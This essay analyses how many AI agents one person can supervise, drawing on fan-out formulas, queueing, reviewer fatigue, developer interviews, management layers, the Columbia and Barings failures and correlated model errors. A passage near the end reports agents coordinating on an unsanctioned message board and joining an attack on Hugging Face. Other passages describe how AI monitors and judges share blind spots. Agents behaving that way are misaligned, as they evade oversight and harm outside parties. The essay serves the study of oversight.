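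These studies also involved far fewer people or tasks per supervisor than the 1,000 agents a company might assign. The anaesthesiologists covered at most four operations at a time, and the average chief executive never had more than about ten direct reports. If the risk in the anaesthesia study kept rising in a straight line, someone covering 1,000 operations would have more than three bad outcomes per patient, so the trend can't continue that far. Most refunds also need far less attention than a patient under anaesthetic. A company that wants to move from ten agents per supervisor to 1,000 would learn more by going to twenty first and auditing a sample of the work.

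## How many decisions one person can review well

One person can supervise twenty agents, or 1,000, only if each agent can work alone while the others get attention. Researchers who study how people supervise robots use the term fan-out for the maximum number of robots one person can keep working well at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its work falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up to that standard.

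fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an AI agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs a three-minute check, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can handle, is 45/3 + 1 = 16. The person checks one agent while the other fifteen work, and gets back to the first just as it needs another check. In the company with 1,000 agents, each agent needs three minutes of attention once in an eight-hour day, which gives a fan-out of 160.

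A fan-out of 16 requires that no two agents need the person at the same time. If the times vary at random around the same averages, several agents will often need the person at once. On average, only about 13 of the 16 would then be working, and each three-minute check would keep an agent from working for about 11 minutes, most of them spent waiting.

Until recently, agents also rarely worked alone for 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. In January 2026, only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and the median was about 45 seconds. If a person needed 45 seconds to check each 45-second stretch, fan-out would be two. Newer models can handle longer tasks, so these times have probably grown since.

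### What happened when people supervised robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people steer simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood counted how many were moving at any moment. They ran the trials as races with cash prizes because some earlier participants had collected their fee without trying very hard.

| Type of robot | Robots moving, harder mazes | Robots moving, easier mazes |
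|---|---|---|
| Stops when it meets an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out rose a great deal with more capable robots, as the formula predicts, but fell with faster ones. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot, the average number of robots moving fell from 2.5 to 0.9, because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner.

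The same would happen with fast AI agents. If an agent does its 45 minutes of work in four and a half minutes, fan-out drops from 16 to 2.5. But the person still makes 20 checks an hour, and the agents together still do the same amount of work. An executive who oversees three fast agents may have as much to judge as one who oversees sixteen slow ones.

Olsen and Wood also found that a robot's abilities don't determine how long people leave it alone. They first measured neglect time by letting robots run without a user, which consistently overestimated it. Real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

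*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out. The further the person's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further fan-out fell below its maximum. An executive who checks every 15 minutes on agents that could run for 45 can supervise only six. One who waits 90 minutes can cover more agents, but each may spend half its time stuck or doing the wrong thing.

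People can also fail to notice that a machine needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. When they added the time a drone spends waiting for help to the interaction time in the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed help.

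The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where the operator handled only exceptions, which is closer to the executive's job. A cut of that size would reduce a fan-out of 16 to about ten. An AI agent draws attention to itself when it escalates a case, so an executive should lose less time this way on escalated cases. The delay is likely to be much longer for mistakes that the agents don't report.

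Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In an eight-hour day, that is 5.6 hours, or 112 three-minute cases. The executive who reviews exceptions for five hours stays under this limit, but the seven managers each spend a little over seven hours on exceptions, or 89% of the day. The company would need nine managers to bring that below 70%. Flying drones is very different from reviewing refunds, so 70% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a company can have too few managers even before it removes any.

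### When cases arrive faster than reviews

Fan-out starts from the number of agents, but a reviewer's queue can be easier to measure. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one person reviews them in order, and the length of a review varies around an average. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

mean wait = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases one person can review in an hour, and arrivals is the number that come in each hour. A reviewer who needs three minutes per case has a capacity of 20 cases an hour.

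| Cases arriving per hour | Mean wait, including the review |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | The backlog keeps growing |

Going from 10 cases an hour to 15 adds six minutes to the wait, but going from 18 to 19 adds half an hour. A company that adds a few agents at a time could therefore see little change for months and then have a serious delay within a week. The executive with 1,000 agents and no managers receives 125 cases an hour and can review only 20, so the backlog grows by 105 every hour.

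*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of many agents can fail. Oversight saturates when more cases need attention than the people in charge can handle. Escalating more cases then adds no protection, because the new cases only make the others wait longer.

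The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so waits will be longer if many agents make the same mistake at once and their cases arrive together. It also assumes that the reviewer spends just as long on each case when forty others are waiting. Most people would probably hurry, which would keep the queue short but make their reviews less accurate, and the formula doesn't account for accuracy.

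### When the reviewer gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the cases add up. The simulation uses 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as installing software or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and deliberately included many that are hard to classify. An AI model or a set of simple rules gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software sends the reviewer every action that reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through without review but tires the reviewer more.

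The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before they start to tire. When C is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20% at the 90th, where it stays.

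Turan tried many different risk scores as the cut-off and recorded how many dangerous actions got past both the software and the reviewer.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does worse in all three cases because the reviewer uses up attention on safe actions and has less left for dangerous ones. Turan also tested a perfect reviewer, unaffected by fatigue, and counted a wrongly allowed action from the "block" group as fifty times as bad as a false alarm. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. A company that ignores fatigue could therefore choose a stricter rule and end up less safe.

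This depends on the software being able to tell, at least roughly, which actions are dangerous. If it picked actions at random, escalating more of them would catch more dangerous ones on average, since even the most tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see. The order also matters, because a reviewer who could read the riskiest cases first would lose nothing by receiving the safer ones afterwards. The refund shop could sort a day's disputed refunds that way, but an agent's request to delete a file may need an immediate answer.

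The software in the simulation was also fairly weak, and two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. Ordinary office work surely contains a much smaller share of dangerous actions, so we can infer little about a typical company from the miss rates in the table.

What counts as a miss is partly a matter of opinion. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" one called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but managers also disagree about risk. A company has to decide what counts as a wrong decision before it can measure anyone's oversight bandwidth.

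### The same curve with 1,000 exceptions

With C at 50, Turan's curve implies that one executive reviewing all 1,000 daily exceptions in the company with 1,000 agents would catch, on average, about 26% of the dangerous ones. Seven managers with about 143 exceptions each would catch 59%, and twenty reviewers with 50 each would catch them all.

Turan assumed this curve and didn't fit it to data on people, so these percentages aren't predictions. Small changes to the assumptions move them a long way:

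| Assumption | One executive | Seven managers | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve with C = 50 | 26% | 59% | 100% |
| Reviewers tire after 100 cases instead of 50 | 30% | 87% | 100% |
| Reliability never falls below 60% | 62% | 77% | 100% |
| Reviewers recover fully over lunch | 31% | 93% | 100% |

A good lunch break helps the managers more than doubling their stamina would. Neither change helps the executive much, because the executive passes the ninetieth case early in the day and judges nearly all the rest at the lowest reliability on the curve. The executive's result therefore depends almost entirely on how careful an exhausted person is, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

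The executive's last place in every row isn't evidence either. The model assumes that all reviewers are equally able and that reliability never improves as the load grows, so dividing the same cases among more people can't make the results worse. The order could change if the executive understood the cases much better than the managers did.

The curve also includes no time limit. It is based on the executive reviewing all 1,000 cases, but at three minutes each, only 160 fit in an eight-hour day. An executive who stopped after 160 would catch about nine of the 100 dangerous cases.

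Another generous assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers do, so the true miss rates would be higher than the simulated ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual, although most of those prompts are probably safe. A habit would carry over from one day to the next, so approval fatigue might affect even the first case of the day.

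Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to replace the assumed curve, and a company could run a small version. It could plant cases with known mistakes at different points in the day and record what share each reviewer catches. If a manager caught nine in ten of the planted mistakes among the first fifty cases but only six in ten after the hundredth, the company would know roughly where to set the limit.

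### Fatigue that workers report

Some evidence suggests that overseeing AI tires people, though most of it is self-reported. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues describe a survey by the consultancy BCG of 1,488 US workers at large companies. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said yes when asked if they had ever experienced it. A single episode would be enough for a yes, so the figure doesn't show how many people are regularly too tired to review well.

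Overseeing AI agents was the strongest source of strain in the survey, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Workers who did a lot of this oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. One senior engineering manager described "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem."

AI tired some people, but those who used it to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. This difference matters for an executive directly above 1,000 agents, because the agents do the repetitive work and the executive's remaining work is nearly all oversight.

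The workers who reported brain fry also reported 39% more major errors and, according to UNLEASH (2026), 11% more minor ones. It is hard to tell how serious this is without knowing how many errors the other workers made, since a rise from five major errors a year to seven is about 40%, and so is a rise from fifty to seventy. People can report only the errors they noticed, and a tired person may notice fewer. But someone who has just made an embarrassing mistake may be more likely to remember being tired. The survey can't show whether fatigue caused the errors.

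Workers reported higher productivity with two AI tools than with one, the highest with three, and lower productivity with four or more. Fortune says productivity "plummeted" beyond three tools, but people who need that many may have more complicated jobs. The result also doesn't show that people can manage only three agents, because one tool can run fifty agents and another can be a chatbot that runs none.

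About 9% of people in management and leadership reported "brain fry", compared with 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro. Managers may be better at delegating, or they may just spend less of the day with AI. If the second explanation is right, giving them hundreds of agents would remove the advantage.

BCG recommends that companies limit how many agents each person uses at once. It also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when companies worry about adopting AI badly.

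### The shortcuts developers take

Interviews with software developers better show how people cope when they can't check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used agents daily, in July and August 2025. The developers gave agents rules before starting, such as a list of files never to delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They reviewed the agent's output afterwards but rarely watched it work.

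Most of the effort the developers described went into the final review, which they found hard. One said he could read his own code much faster than someone else's, as with handwriting. They also had to restart the review after every correction, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something elsewhere.

Repeat reviews can overload a reviewer. Suppose 15 new cases an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 20, and the reviewer sends three in ten back for the agent to fix. Those cases return for another full review, and three in ten fail again each time. Each hour's new cases therefore require more than 21 reviews in total, so the reviewer falls steadily behind.

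Many of the developers therefore took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes to see if anything looked odd. Several trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

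Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. A good set of tests can catch mistakes that a tired reader would miss, and checking the results might take one minute instead of ten, which would let a person check ten times as many pieces of work. But a person can review more work well only if the shortcut catches enough of the errors, and skimming code in an unfamiliar language probably doesn't.

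The study didn't measure how many mistakes the developers missed. All 17 were volunteers describing their own habits, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they felt little need to watch them. One developer still read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. An executive overseeing 1,000 agents might have to answer similar questions from customers or a board about how the agents' work was done, without having read any of it.

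### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

The shortcuts look less worrying if people learn over time which checks matter. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy offers some support for this. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

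Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This conclusion is plausible, and approving every action is a poor benchmark if people do it out of habit.

There is also some evidence that less intervention can coincide with better work. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model and the product were improving during this period, so staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

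However, an interruption doesn't always mean that somebody caught an error. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder projects. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even these users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. This could be good judgment or inattention, and we can't tell which because nobody checked whether the uninterrupted turns contained mistakes.

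Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Anthropic studied individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so people can't easily approve each one, but wrong steps are presumably also hardest to spot in these tasks.

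Claude made up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is encouraging if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic says it may not. The agents in Trinh and colleagues' tests failed to ask about many of the gaps in their instructions.

The argument that experienced users supervise differently is therefore reasonable for programmers, who can run code to see whether it works and can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic itself warns that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. At the refund shop, a reviewer can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one without reading the customer's messages and the returns policy.

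Most of these users were also probably directing one agent, or a few, on a project they had chosen themselves. The company with 1,000 agents completes 20,000 tasks a day. If each task were a single turn and the executive interrupted 9% of them, the executive would have to step in 1,800 times a day, or about once every 16 seconds over eight hours. An experienced programmer's habits won't help an executive who can't keep track of what the agents are doing.

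Experience may even make some people worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that supervisors need. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator gets less practice as a machine does more by itself, and is less prepared when it fails. A refund manager who learned to spot forged receipts by settling disputes every day may lose that skill after two years of approving an agent's decisions.

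Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using AI to write. The two papers also aren't entirely independent, because Passi worked on the developer study too. Nobody seems to have followed the same supervisors of AI agents for years to see whether they get better or worse.

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate overseers before their attention fades, keep up their skills in the underlying work and train them to recognise fatigue. A company with seven managers could have each one regularly spend a day settling refunds by hand while the other six cover the queue. If a company has left one executive in charge of all its agents, nobody can take over while that executive rests or does the underlying work.

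## Whether layers catch errors or hide them

An executive who oversees 1,000 agents alone has nobody to share the reviewing or catch a wrong decision before it takes effect. A layer of managers gives each case a second look. But the managers also stand between the executive and the work, so the executive may never learn of a problem they miss or don't report.

### A second signature

People who judge projects sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study how these mistakes combine under different organisational structures. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough.

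Suppose the agents at the refund shop propose 1,000 large refunds a month, 900 of them justified. A manager approves 95% of the justified refunds and mistakenly approves 20% of the others. The shop could add a second manager who is just as good and makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Who has to approve | Justified refunds paid | Unjustified refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 855 | 20 |
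| Both of two managers | 812 | 4 |
| Either of two managers | 898 | 36 |

Compared with one manager, requiring both signatures stops 16 more unjustified refunds but turns away 43 more customers who deserved their money. Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of each mistake. Requiring both approvals is better than requiring either one when

B × b(1 − b) × L > G × g(1 − g) × V

B is the number of bad proposals, b is the chance that a reviewer approves a bad one, and L is the loss if it goes ahead. G is the number of good proposals, g is the chance that a reviewer approves a good one, and V is the value of carrying it out. In this example, a second signature is worthwhile only if an unjustified refund does at least 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a justified one. A ratio that high seems unlikely for kettles, but it could easily apply to a large payment to a new supplier.

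The example also assumes that the two managers make their mistakes independently. If each misses 20% of errors, both miss only 4%. If they always miss the same errors, the second manager adds nothing. In between, the checkers might share a blind spot that accounts for half of what each of them misses:

| Errors that get through | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
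| Half of each check's misses are in a shared blind spot | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| All checks miss the same errors | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With the shared blind spot, even a hundred checks would let 10% of errors through.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know someone else will check. If having a colleague raises each manager's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the two together miss about 20% of errors, roughly the same share that one manager missed alone.

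### What gets lost on the way up

In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that layers limit how large a firm can usefully grow, because each one loses some information. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and multiplied the fractions from level to level (described in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). If each of three layers passes on 90% of what matters, about 73% arrives. If news of a problem goes up through those layers and the remedy comes back down, about 53% is left.

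Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a chain. In one case, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. The first drawing was an owl and the last was recognisably a cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains often felt satisfied they had passed on everything important. Williamson therefore expected some loss even when subordinates want exactly what their boss wants, and more when they don't.

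Fewer layers mean fewer handoffs, but each manager has more subordinates and less time to listen to each. With ten subordinates per manager, a firm of 100 workers needs two handoffs between the workers and the top. With five per manager, it needs three. If each handoff in the first firm preserves 90% of what matters, 81% reaches the top. The second firm does better only if the extra attention raises the share preserved at each handoff above about 93%.

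In the company with 1,000 agents, removing the managers cuts two handoffs to one, but the executive has time to read only 160 of the day's 1,000 exceptions. Even if the executive understands those perfectly, the other 84% go unread. With the managers in place, two handoffs that each preserve 90% of what matters would lose 19% of it. The gap is large, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since a good summary drops mostly unimportant cases.

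The economists Marris and Mueller argued that good monitoring could correct errors as a message moves along. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their reply is right for a chain where each person hears only from the one below. But an executive who can open the agents' original records can check them without relying on the chain, if somebody suspects a detail is missing.

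Their conclusion is gloomier than Williamson's. They use a simulation to argue that every organisation, with or without a hierarchy, eventually reaches a point where the boss lacks the information even to diagnose what is wrong. If they are right, removing layers doesn't solve the problem, though the simulation doesn't predict when a real company would reach that point.

Managers also have reasons to soften bad news. A problem in a team reflects badly on whoever runs it, and a manager who raises a false alarm may find it harder to be taken seriously next time. Managers can soften news without lying. Suppose a refund manager writes, "We may be paying some customers twice, and we can't tell how many." The head of operations reports "a possible overpayment, under investigation", and the chief executive's summary says that refunds are on budget. Each version is defensible, but the chief executive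 never learns that nobody knows the size of the loss.

### The Columbia shuttle

Something similar happened at NASA in January 2003. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. The official investigation, as recounted by the news site Spaceflight Now, found that NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images and that there were at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The shuttle's managers decided against getting the images. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, wrote an email objecting strongly but never sent it, and later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. His team thought it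 had to prove that the images were essential, which was very hard to do without seeing the wing.

The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model instead. The foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces the model was based on. The engineers thought it was 640 times larger, and they noted this at the bottom of a slide. They briefed a manager for forty minutes, and he then gave the team running the mission a spoken summary of about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty but said that the analysis showed no danger to the flight. The chair took this to mean that the shuttle might need repairs after landing, and nobody asked a technical question.

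The Columbia case is strong evidence that doubts can get lost between the people who do an analysis and the people who act on it, but weaker evidence that NASA had too many layers. A tile expert who wrongly believed the damage was minor had already told the chair so directly, in her office. When debris hit another shuttle in 1988, NASA had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the second day of the flight. Columbia carried no robotic arm for such an inspection, but the earlier case shows that a large hierarchy can respond quickly to a warning.

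NASA's layers also failed as checks before the launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and successive reviews accepted the risk largely because those shuttles had returned safely. One safety office report estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. Investigators later found that foam had come off that area on about one flight in ten. Several offices signed off on the launch, but they relied on much the same reasoning, so their approvals gave far less protection than the same number of independent checks would have.

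Sah and Stiglitz's distinction suggests that NASA might have done better to let any one manager order photographs. Requiring several people to agree makes sense for a launch, because a disastrous launch is much worse than an expensive delay, but the same rule is dangerous for a warning. If three managers would each independently approve 90% of the requests that matter, 27% of those requests fail when all three must agree, and only 0.1% fail when any one of them can order the photographs. NASA would also have taken more unnecessary photographs, but those cost very little compared with a shuttle.

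A company with AI agents could likewise require two approvals for a payment it can't reverse, while letting any single manager pause the agents making it.

### The trader at Barings

Barings, a London bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because nobody effectively supervised Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. He was allowed to make only low-risk trades that exploited price differences between two exchanges, but for more than two years he also made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds. The losses totalled £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry.

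Leeson could hide the losses because he managed both the traders and the office that processed their trades. He also had several reporting lines, so it was unclear who was responsible for supervising him. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes the inquiry's finding that "No one in management accepts responsibility for Leeson's activities" between October 1993 and the start of 1995.

Better supervision might have saved Barings. At the end of 1994 its hidden losses were a little over £200 million, and it had about £350 million of capital on its books. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million. A quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day, so by that stage even a monthly check could have been too late.

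Barings shows the damage that one unsupervised person can do, but adding a layer might not have prevented it. Leeson already had several managers, and each could assume that another was watching him. The group's securities arm also received daily details of the exchange's demands for cash to cover his trades, according to *Risk* magazine's *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. An internal audit in August 1994 warned that he controlled both offices, but management acted on its recommendations too slowly or not at all.

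The managers also had little reason to ask questions. About half of the bank's profits went into bonuses, Human Factors 101 reports, and Leeson appeared to be making large profits. Another manager who relied on Leeson's figures and shared in the bonuses would probably have missed the same problems.

Leeson fled the night a settlements clerk in Singapore asked about a discrepancy and couldn't get an explanation. The clerk was much more junior than Leeson but had access to a record that didn't match his story. The Reserve Bank of Australia's lessons from the inquiry include separating duties, making clear who is responsible for each business, and fixing the weaknesses that auditors find. A company with AI agents could apply the first lesson by making sure an agent that pays refunds can't also alter the only record of what it paid.

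Neither case shows how often layers succeed, because governments don't hold inquiries into disasters that a manager quietly prevented.

### When agents fail together

Garicano's formula for the size of a layer uses the average number of problems that reach it. The average works well if workers get stuck independently, because one clerk's bad day then tends to offset another's good one. If each of the 20,000 daily tasks in the company with 1,000 agents independently had a 5% chance of becoming an exception, the managers would receive between 940 and 1,060 cases on about 19 days in 20. Seven managers can review 1,120 cases in an eight-hour day, so they would nearly always keep up.

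Copies of one model can all get stuck on the same day. Suppose 4% of tasks become exceptions on nineteen days out of twenty, but on the twentieth a supplier changes its invoices and the rate jumps to 24%. The average is still 5%, yet 4,800 cases arrive on the bad day, and the managers end it with 3,680 left over. They can handle only 320 extra cases on an ordinary day, so they need more than eleven working days to clear the queue.

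That assumes they settle the cases one at a time. Five in six of the cases on the bad day have the same cause, so one new instruction about invoices might settle 4,000 of them. Even an executive working alone would probably notice the pattern. A surge of cases can be a useful warning, and it is far easier to deal with than 4,000 agent mistakes that look like finished work.

If the agents misread invoices without realising it, they won't flag them as exceptions, and the company depends on a checker that doesn't share the agents' blind spots. The AI manager in Anthropic's office shop shared those of the agent it managed. Using a different company's model for the checker should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both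 wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. The paper also used older models and mostly exam-style questions, not agents' work. But another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offers similar evidence. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, better models could make each check more accurate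 but a second check less useful.

People's mistakes can overlap with the software's too, so a company can't assume that a human check is independent. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's. The commands that the reviewer missed may have looked more harmless to everyone.

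Agents that communicate can also go wrong together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A supervisor who looks at one agent at a time could easily miss coordination on that scale.

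### Where a human layer adds most

A manager above AI agents adds most by noticing mistakes that the agents and the automated reviewer miss. This can matter more than the manager's overall accuracy. Suppose the automated reviewer misses 20% of errors. A manager who misses 40%, but independently of the reviewer, reduces the share that goes uncaught to 8%. A more careful manager who misses only 20%, half of them in a blind spot shared with the reviewer, leaves 11% uncaught.

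Managers stay more independent if they read the customer's message before the agent's account of it, and if their pay doesn't depend on how many cases the agents close. But if all seven managers read summaries written by the model that runs the agents, they may together provide only one check, which shares most of the agents' blind spots.

The executive also needs to see some of the raw work. With managers in place, the executive spends five hours a day on exceptions and could spend another hour reading twenty random closed cases. If a problem affects 5% of cases but is missing from the managers' reports, the executive has a 64% chance of reading an example in a day and a 99% chance in a five-day week. Recognising the problem is harder, particularly for someone who has never done the work. Still, the chief executives who flattened their firms to get unfiltered information could have got some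 of it this way without removing anyone. An executive without managers, who already faces fifty hours of reviews a day, is much less likely to find that hour.

Raw records help only if people can understand them. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift "beyond human legibility". If that happens, a manager who opens the log may have to ask an AI system what it means, which would again make the manager's check less independent.

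Managers need a way to report past their own superior. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the Columbia investigators recommended a separate engineering authority with its own budget and no responsibility for schedules or costs. At Barings, the auditors found the weakness but couldn't make management fix it. If one executive directs all of a company's agents, managers may have to bypass that executive, so they would need access to the board.

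Such a channel will attract some false alarms and personal grievances, and an executive may dislike it. But if each of the seven managers used it once a month, the board would receive 84 reports a year, and one person could read them all in full.
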